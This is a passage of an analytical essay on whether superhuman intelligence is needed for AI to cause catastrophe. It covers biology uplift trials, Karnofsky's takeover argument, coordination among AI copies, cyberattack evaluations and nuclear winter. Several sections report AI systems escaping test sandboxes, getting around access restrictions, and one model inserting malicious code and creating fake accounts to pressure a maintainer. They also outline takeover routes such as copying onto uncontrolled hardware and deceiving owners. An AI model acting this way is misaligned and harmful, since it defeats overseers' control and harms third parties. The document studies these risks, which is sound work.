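The history of weapons programmes can't show whether AI has changed this, so researchers have begun to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. The results depend heavily on whether the task is to answer questions or do the work.

The best-known set of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. A question with six statements has 64 possible answers, so guessing hardly ever works. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, puts the experts' accuracy at 21.1 per cent on the questions without images. In 2025 the best model,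 OpenAI's o3, did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

Novices also do much better at such questions with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of biology eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks. Some could use large language models (LLMs) as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

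Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found something very different in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

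Only four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers had planned for many more successes. The superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed beforehand, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also expected many more. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

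The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. About 69 per cent of them learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range only just reaches the bottom of the range for questions.

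Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, but novices often don't know what to ask or when to doubt an answer. Second, the participants may have used the models poorly; two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe.

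Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason when they read the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right components on a computer and then put them together by hand. Many of the 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right components also asked for wrong ones, and then used those. The original count included all 56, and only 12 finished the task, which made it look as if most had failed at the manual work. Only 29 people started the lab work with the right components and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the success rate that the original count implied.

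Much of what looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have been bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so a new trial might well find more uplift. I would treat the 2025 result as a lower limit for today's models. Still, 17 of the 29 people who had the right plan failed, even though the 29 were probably more capable than average.

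Other recent assessments measure different things, which makes them easy to misread. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial in which 527 teams played attackers. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Sixty-seven specialists judged the results without knowing which teams had used AI. Uplift was below the study's threshold for concern overall and slightly above it for radiological threats, and biology was the least worrying of the four areas. This can be consistent with novices being four times as accurate, because someone who goes from 1 to 4 per cent of a workable plan is still harmless.

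The same source lists results from earlier studies. Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Opus 4 model found that people scored 2.53 times as high with the model's help, a result that contributed to the company's decision to release it under stricter safeguards. But a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants found no evidence that AI improved their performance. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from a similar comparison that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

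All these laboratory results are about novices. The people best placed to use AI for harm may be trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and can tell good advice from bad. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. All five involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained scientists.

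### How far better reasoning can replace experiments

There are three separate arguments that these limits are temporary. The first is that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments. Suppose one component in a million is faulty, and a single test can show whether any chosen group contains it. Testing the components one at a time would take about half a million tests on average. Testing half of them, then half of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, takes only 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At one test a day, good reasoning cuts the work from more than a thousand years to less than three weeks.

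But each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of suspects, so no amount of intelligence can guarantee success in fewer than 20 tests without some other source of information. A clever student finds the method as easily as a superintelligence would, so intelligence beyond the student's doesn't help in this example.

Real research is rarely so tidy, and there may be far more room for improvement. Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. It comes from a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks that more and better researchers could make discoveries this important at least ten times as fast. The discovery looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the journals of the 1980s also described thousands of curiosities that led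 nowhere. Even so, it suggests that some of the delay in biology comes from a shortage of ideas rather than of experiments.

Better reasoning therefore eases the limits set by time and missing data, sometimes enormously. It can't remove the unpredictability of chaotic systems or supply materials, and someone still has to build a design even when no more experiments are needed.

### Whether AI can teach or replace skilled hands

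The second argument is that AI can coach a beginner. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time a beginner needs |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
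| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has described | Years |

They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the skills near the top, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that serious programmes also needed the skills near the bottom. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which skills a dangerous project requires, and less about how hard each is to learn.

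The 2025 trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on careful technique. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Coaching should help most in the middle of the table, where a beginner needs someone to notice that a step has gone wrong. It may also come to help near the bottom, since diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is mostly reasoning, though coaching doesn't make cells grow faster.

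The third argument is that nobody needs hands-on laboratory skill if machines can do the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

A robot doesn't need manual skill, but it does need complete instructions, and written procedures often contain gaps and errors that a good technician would correct without thinking. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs such errors. It classified them correctly 66.9 per cent of the time, only two percentage points better than the best ordinary language model, and learning from worked examples added another 10.7 points. Tacit knowledge therefore still matters when a robot does the work, because the instructions have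 to include it, though software can sometimes find what is missing.

Simulated laboratories can hide this problem, because a plan that works in a simulator may still fail in a real laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which uses a simulator to check AI plans for a common genetic procedure, acknowledges that the simulator can't capture all the variation in ingredients, handling and growth.

Robots would also save some time, mainly in handling. A reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the website GreaterWrong suggested that human-like robots could make physical experiments at least ten times as fast as working through people. Robots may speed up the handling that much, but if an experiment takes one day of handling and six days of waiting for cells to grow, a tenfold speedup in handling shortens it only from 7 days to 6.1.

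Paying a company to do the work gets round the skill limit more completely than coaching or robots do, because the company's staff already know how to do it. But those staff can ask what the work is for and refuse. A customer who relies on a laboratory, even an automated one, needs other people's permission.

None of the three arguments has much bearing on materials. A robot can't use an ingredient that nobody will sell to its owner, however good the plan is. An intelligent agent that could choose its method would therefore have a reason to prefer one that needs few materials, such as a cyberattack.

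## Numbers, coordination and access

An agent that lacks the skills or materials to do harm alone may be able to get them from others. The power claim is about single agents, but armies, governments and companies have done far more damage than any lone genius. If numbers can make up for intelligence, AI no cleverer than an ordinary professional could be dangerous once there were enough copies. The danger would depend on how well the copies worked together and what people let them do.

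### Why groups outdo individuals

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with two ships and more than 120 men to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all the men died. Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich retells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), along with that of the explorers Burke and Wills, who starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha lived well. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903, he learned from the Inuit how to make fur clothing and drive dog sleds. He then completed the route Franklin had been looking for.

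Henrich's explanation is that people copy skills that no one person could have worked out, and each generation adds a little. He illustrates this with two imaginary populations. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. In both populations, someone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. If p is the chance of inventing it alone and k is the number of friends, the share q of people who end up with the invention satisfies

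q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q/2)ᵏ.

By this calculation, 18 per cent of the Geniuses and 99.9 per cent of the Butterflies end up with the invention. Even if each Genius had a 50 per cent chance of making it alone, only two-thirds of them would end up with it.

But the Butterflies do well only because each has some chance of making the invention. If none of them can make it, p and q are both 0, however many friends they have. Grace makes an exception for mathematics for the same reason.

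Groups also gain by dividing the work. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men, each doing only a few of the steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20. Part of that gain comes from the time it takes a person to learn a trade, so copies of an AI would gain less from specialising, because each copy already has every skill the others have.

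Grace applies the usual argument for an AI catastrophe to corporations. They pursue goals, do things no individual could do, and have aims that differ from the public's, yet none has taken over the world and few people expect one to end civilisation. She suggests one reason may be that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. A corporation made entirely of AI copies would not have that safeguard.

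### What it costs to work together

Large groups spend much of their effort on keeping their members informed. Fred Brooks, who managed development of a large operating system at IBM, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that n people have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. He concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the existing staff must stop to train the newcomers. Most organisations cope by having people report to managers, which saves time but means nobody at the top sees everything.

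A group that plans to do harm must also keep its plans secret. Suppose that each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plot in a given year, by talking, making a mistake or changing sides. The chance that N members keep it secret for a year is

(1 − 0.001)ᴺ.

With ten members this is 99 per cent, with 1,000 it is 37 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Governments can run large secret projects because they can pay, watch and imprison people, and most staff don't need to know the purpose. A group without those powers has to stay small or act quickly.

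Copies of an AI might avoid some of these difficulties. They need no wages, and one copy can share everything it has learned by sending its files. It is less clear whether they could trust one another.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that numbers could be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI with roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has six steps:

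1. Someone builds AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Training it takes far more compute than running it, so its developer can immediately run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money and find ways to use hardware more efficiently, and their number grows into the billions.
4. They share the aim of overthrowing humanity and coordinate to achieve it.
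5. They secure enough property and hardware that people can't shut them all down.
6. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, can defeat it.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth step for the sake of argument and leaves AI's motives for later essays. That is reasonable here, because the capacity to cause harm is what an agent could do if it tried. But that capacity includes the ability to coordinate, and he says only in a note that AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another.

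Karnofsky adds that in the fifth step the copies might recruit people to rent servers in their own names, or make a company believe that its AI was working for it when the AI was really serving itself. If people ran only a few copies, one that escaped might find plenty of spare computers to copy itself onto. Karnofsky also compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison leaves out the AIs' greatest weakness, which is that they run in data centres that humans own and can switch off, whereas people on another planet would have their own power stations. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts that it would stop them.

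The sixth step is the most plausible. Humans would be rash to count on beating an opponent with as many skilled members as humanity and comparable resources, even though smaller armies have often beaten larger ones. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the AIs would ever have those numbers and resources.

### How many copies the hardware could run

The second step rests on a calculation that anyone can redo. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate the compute that human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. There are about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the compute used for training could instead run

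10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year.

That would be 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked around the clock instead of 2,000 hours a year, they would do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs are very uncertain. The training figure is about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. The running figure is a tenth of the report's central estimate. The two inputs are also linked, because a model that takes less compute to train is usually smaller and takes less compute to run.

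A different method avoids guessing the size of the model. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training a model with P adjustable numbers on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D calculations, and running it takes about 2 × P per token. The compute for training could therefore produce

6PD / 2P = 3D

tokens, whatever the size of the model. If D is 50 trillion, that makes 150 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping uses about 1.6 billion a year, so the same compute could run about 95,000 copies for a year. If a person thinks at about the speed of speech, three tokens a second, those copies would think about 17 times as fast and never sleep. They would do as much thinking as seven million people.

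| Assumptions | Copies running for a year | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 320 million | 1.4 billion |
| The same, with ten times the compute to run a copy | 32 million | 140 million |
| The same, with a hundredth of the compute for training | 3.2 million | 14 million |
| 50 trillion training tokens, 50 tokens a second | 95,000 | 7 million |

The last column assumes that each copy gets as much done in an hour of thinking as a competent professional, which the models of 2026 do in some fields but not in others. The token method also ignores practical losses, since chips usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training, and agents spend many tokens rereading their own notes.

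Seven million workers would be roughly the workforce of a small European country, many more than any company employs but far too few to rival humanity. Karnofsky's third step, growth, therefore matters more than the starting number. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 200, a gap that growth would cover in about five years if the hardware available for AI tripled every year. During those years, people would still decide who got the new chips and what ran on them.

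### Whether copies work well together

Companies have started to run AI agents in large teams, and the results are mixed. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described its attempts to have many agents write one program. When the agents had equal status and shared a list of tasks, 20 of them did only as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor had more success when it made some agents planners and others workers, which let it run hundreds at once.

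The following month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. They produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. At one stage all 16 kept fixing the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs, and Carlini had to change the set-up so they could work on different parts.

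These failures look like the ones Brooks described, and people solved them with the same remedies of managers and separate tasks. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem show that far larger teams can succeed, but that team had a single, precisely stated goal and could check whether it had reached it.

More copies also help less when the work has to happen in a certain order. If a share s of a job can't be divided, N copies finish it faster by a factor of

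1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 5 per cent of a job can't be divided, even a billion copies of an AI can't do the job more than 20 times as fast as one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, found that adding agents can also make performance worse. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team tested did worse than a single agent. On a financial task that the agents could split up, however, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent.

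Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 101 advisers is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 60 per cent. A trick that fools one copy may fool them all, which would help anyone defending against them.

Having the same training also doesn't guarantee the same aims. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Some of the variation between runs must come from differences between models, but it suggests that some copies might not join a plot by the others. Those copies might also report the plot.

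All these teams worked openly on goals that people had given them. Copies plotting against their owners would have to coordinate in secret, so they couldn't use many of the shared lists and managers that made the open teams effective. Karnofsky's fourth step is therefore harder than his note about email suggests, though nothing known about AI rules it out.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that a would-be conqueror of the world need not first be stronger than the rest of it combined. He discusses Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro. Cortés began his final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured the emperor.

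Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards' success to somewhat better technology and to experience. They had useful weapons and horses, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. The Spaniards had already conquered other places, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. They knew when to break a promise and how to find allies, and their opponents often misjudged them. Kokotajlo argues that an AI with a similar edge in technology and cunning might not need godlike powers to take over.

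Many historians give more weight to allies and disease. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spaniards' victories mainly to epidemics, divisions among the native peoples, and steel. Kokotajlo's own figures support Restall on the divisions, since they put between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors on Cortés's side in the final assault. At least 98 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan therefore came from Mexico. Smallpox had already spread through the region, killing people on all sides. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers. The war had followed the death of the previous emperor, possibly from smallpox.

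Kokotajlo replies that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, where European diseases did not help him. He adds that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would have left the American empires far stronger than the invaders. That is doubtful, because an empire that loses most of its people and commanders may lose almost all of its ability to organise a defence. Kokotajlo read more history after writing the essay, and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

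A Spanish failure from the same years suggests that local conditions mattered a lot. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. Narváez's men had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés's. But Florida had no empire with resentful subjects to recruit, and no single ruler whose capture would have given them control of a state.

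The conquests are good evidence that a small group can gain enormous power by recruiting others. Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered, so the conquests are poor evidence that intelligence alone brings such power. The closest parallel would be an AI advising one side in a human conflict, rather than fighting all of humanity at once. Cortés's allies followed him because they wanted the Aztecs defeated, and an AI would likewise need people who expected to gain from helping it.

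### What people let AI do

Access means the permissions, connections and physical means through which decisions take effect. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window has very little access, but it gains much more if a company lets it send emails, move money or run a factory, even though its intelligence has not changed.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on this distinction between an AI's capability and its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They credit technology, rather than intelligence, with the growth of human power since ancient times, and conclude that people can build very capable AI and still prevent it from becoming powerful. They propose methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the permissions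 it needs. They also doubt that AI will ever greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

They expect organisations to grant access slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a later essay, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they warned against confusing a product's release with its adoption. Many months after OpenAI released its reasoning models, most ChatGPT users were not using them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others, gives organisations another reason for caution. Across 14 models, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

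Grace adds that AI systems lack many of the rights that people use to gain power. An ambitious person can save wages, buy property, vote and run for office, while an AI's earnings go to its owner. People who can't tell what an AI wants also have good reason to prefer a person for jobs that need trust. The AI could still influence people through its work, such as by slipping its own message into the advertisements it writes.

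Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues give the strongest reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing it, because companies and governments will give AI access whenever it benefits them, and those that refuse to hand over decisions will fall behind competitors that do. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does that work, governments will depend less on their citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already do.

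Suppose an AI can handle an insurance claim for 50 pence, and a person can check its decision for £5. A company that has a person check every claim pays £5.50 per claim, while one that checks 1 in 20 pays 75 pence. The careful company may stay in business only if the law requires checks or the other company's mistakes become expensive.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that courts often make companies pay for damage, regulators ground aircraft, and customers leave firms that make too many mistakes. But these penalties work best when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slow loss of human influence that no single decision causes, so there might be no accident to warn anyone. Their argument doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people, only cheaper at work that people now do. It therefore supports the view that AI could become powerful, but weakens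 the claim that its power would come from intelligence.

### Cyberattack, where skill goes furthest

Skill alone can do more in cyberattacks than in any other kind of attack, because the attacker needs no factory, ingredients or laboratory skill, and often needs only a computer and an internet connection.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in.

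GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model with a true rate of only 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

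Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

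The models had no login credentials or internet access. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This left an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

The set-up error matters most for the question of whether intelligence decides how much harm an AI can do, because it gave the models access that they had not gained through skill. The test can't show whether they could have got in from outside, avoided detection or caused lasting damage. In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside, to separate the effects of skill and access.

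Other tests have found limits to the same models' skill. The security company Irregular sets models objectives on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

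Breaking into a system is also only the first step towards harming people. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking control of power companies' computers. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within hours. An attack on many systems at once would be much harder to repair, but people could still reach the switches and operate them by hand.

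Attackers have so far used AI mostly to do familiar things faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI has changed the speed, scale and cost of the attacks.

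Defenders have AI too, but they may not be able to use it as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, made this argument in September, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can accept that some of an agent's attempts will fail, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network risks shutting down its own equipment. Defenders therefore have good reason to limit their agents' access, which may leave them slower than attackers.

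### Access that nobody granted

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on people controlling how much access AI has. Several incidents in 2026 show that this control can fail. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, uses to run its service. Nobody had given the models permission to leave, so they gained this access through their own skill.

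The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. People made the first mistake each time by telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search, starting from about 481 million records, found no other cases as serious.

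Less serious cases have occurred outside cybersecurity tests or in ordinary use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

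These incidents show that an agent with a narrow task and an internet connection may treat a limit on its access as an obstacle to get around, though none shows an AI gathering power for its own purposes. Restricting access is therefore less reliable in computing than it is for weapons materials such as plutonium, which software skill alone cannot produce.

In the worst case from AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They could act that quickly because the agents were running on the institute's own systems. An agent would be much harder to stop if it had first copied itself to hardware its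 owner did not control, which is Karnofsky's fifth step.

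## Why catastrophe does not require a superhuman mind

The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were far from superintelligent, and they did little damage. But minds no better than ours have already built weapons that might kill billions of people. This suggests a short argument:

1. People have built the means to cause a catastrophe.
2. None of those people had superhuman intelligence.
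3. Superhuman intelligence is therefore not necessary for the capacity to cause a catastrophe.

The logic is sound, because a single case is enough to show that superhuman intelligence isn't necessary. In the earlier notation, H = f(I, M, C), H can reach catastrophe with I at the human level for at least one combination of means and circumstances. The argument doesn't establish this for other combinations. The first atomic bombs took a government and a huge workforce, and equally clever people without those could not have built one, so ordinary intelligence is not sufficient without resources and access. The example also leaves open how much more a superhuman mind could do with the same means.

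Someone could reasonably call the Manhattan Project as a whole a superhuman intelligence and dispute the second premise on that basis. But on that definition, enough ordinary minds with enough money count as a superhuman one, so a large enough group of ordinary AI systems would too.

Using such weapons also takes much less intelligence than building them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent and without knowing any physics.

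### The arsenals and the doomsday machine

The first premise depends on how many nuclear weapons there are and what they would do. Kristensen and colleagues estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that 3,912 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases at the start of 2026. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 4,012, apparently because it includes about 100 American bombs in Europe. In both sources, 2,100 or slightly more are ready for use at short notice. The world total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, but most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, and the number available to armed forces is now rising again.

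In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a "doomsday machine" that could kill everyone on Earth. Its computer would only have to count the nuclear explosions that sensors detected over the United States and set off the machine automatically at a certain number. Kahn thought the machine would deter attackers very well but rejected it, partly because a single fault could end the human race.

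Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the United States and the Soviet Union had in effect built a doomsday machine without meaning to. In 1961 he had seen the American military's own estimate that its planned attack would kill about 600 million people, many of them in allied and neutral countries. The planners had left out deaths from fire, and nobody yet knew that smoke from the fires might kill more people than the bombs.

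### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises above the clouds, rain can't wash it out, and it may block sunlight for years. Crops then fail even in countries far from the war. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would run out of food. Three of their scenarios show the range:

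| War | Warheads used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the explosions. The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food and make only limited changes to what they grow and eat. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* stresses that the long-term effects would depend heavily on how the food system adapted. ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a disaster, is looking for foods that could make up for failed harvests. Better preparation could therefore save many people, though the war would wreck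 some of the factories, ports and governments needed for the relief effort.

The largest scenario also uses more warheads than all nine nuclear states have deployed. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, suggests 2,000 warheads for a large war. It criticises earlier work for assuming that countries would fire everything they have, and says they would more likely fire about half. If soot decreases in proportion, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than in the scenario where 2.5 billion people run out of food.

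The bigger dispute is about whether the soot would rise high enough. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, who expected fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own. As Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, it mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. The committee found broad agreement that large amounts of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but not on how much soot would get that high.

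Small uncertainties at each step compound. Suppose the estimate multiplies four quantities, such as the number of fires, the fuel in each, the share that becomes soot and the share that rises high enough. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could typically be wrong by a factor of about four if the errors are independent, and by sixteen if they all point the same way. The National Academies consider the fires and the responses of ecosystems and people the most uncertain parts.

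Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported the theory of nuclear winter, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. He thinks the laboratories' interests explain part of the split. He may be right, but opponents of nuclear weapons also have a stake in the answer, and we can't learn how high soot rises from either side's motives. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

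The first premise probably holds even if Reisner is right. A few hundred million deaths in a few weeks, along with the loss of the most powerful countries' governments, ports and fertiliser plants, could well cause civilisation to collapse even without a nuclear winter. But the claim that people of ordinary intelligence can already kill *most* of humanity does depend on nuclear winter.

### False alarms

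Such a war could start without anyone wanting it. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had found nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false reports.

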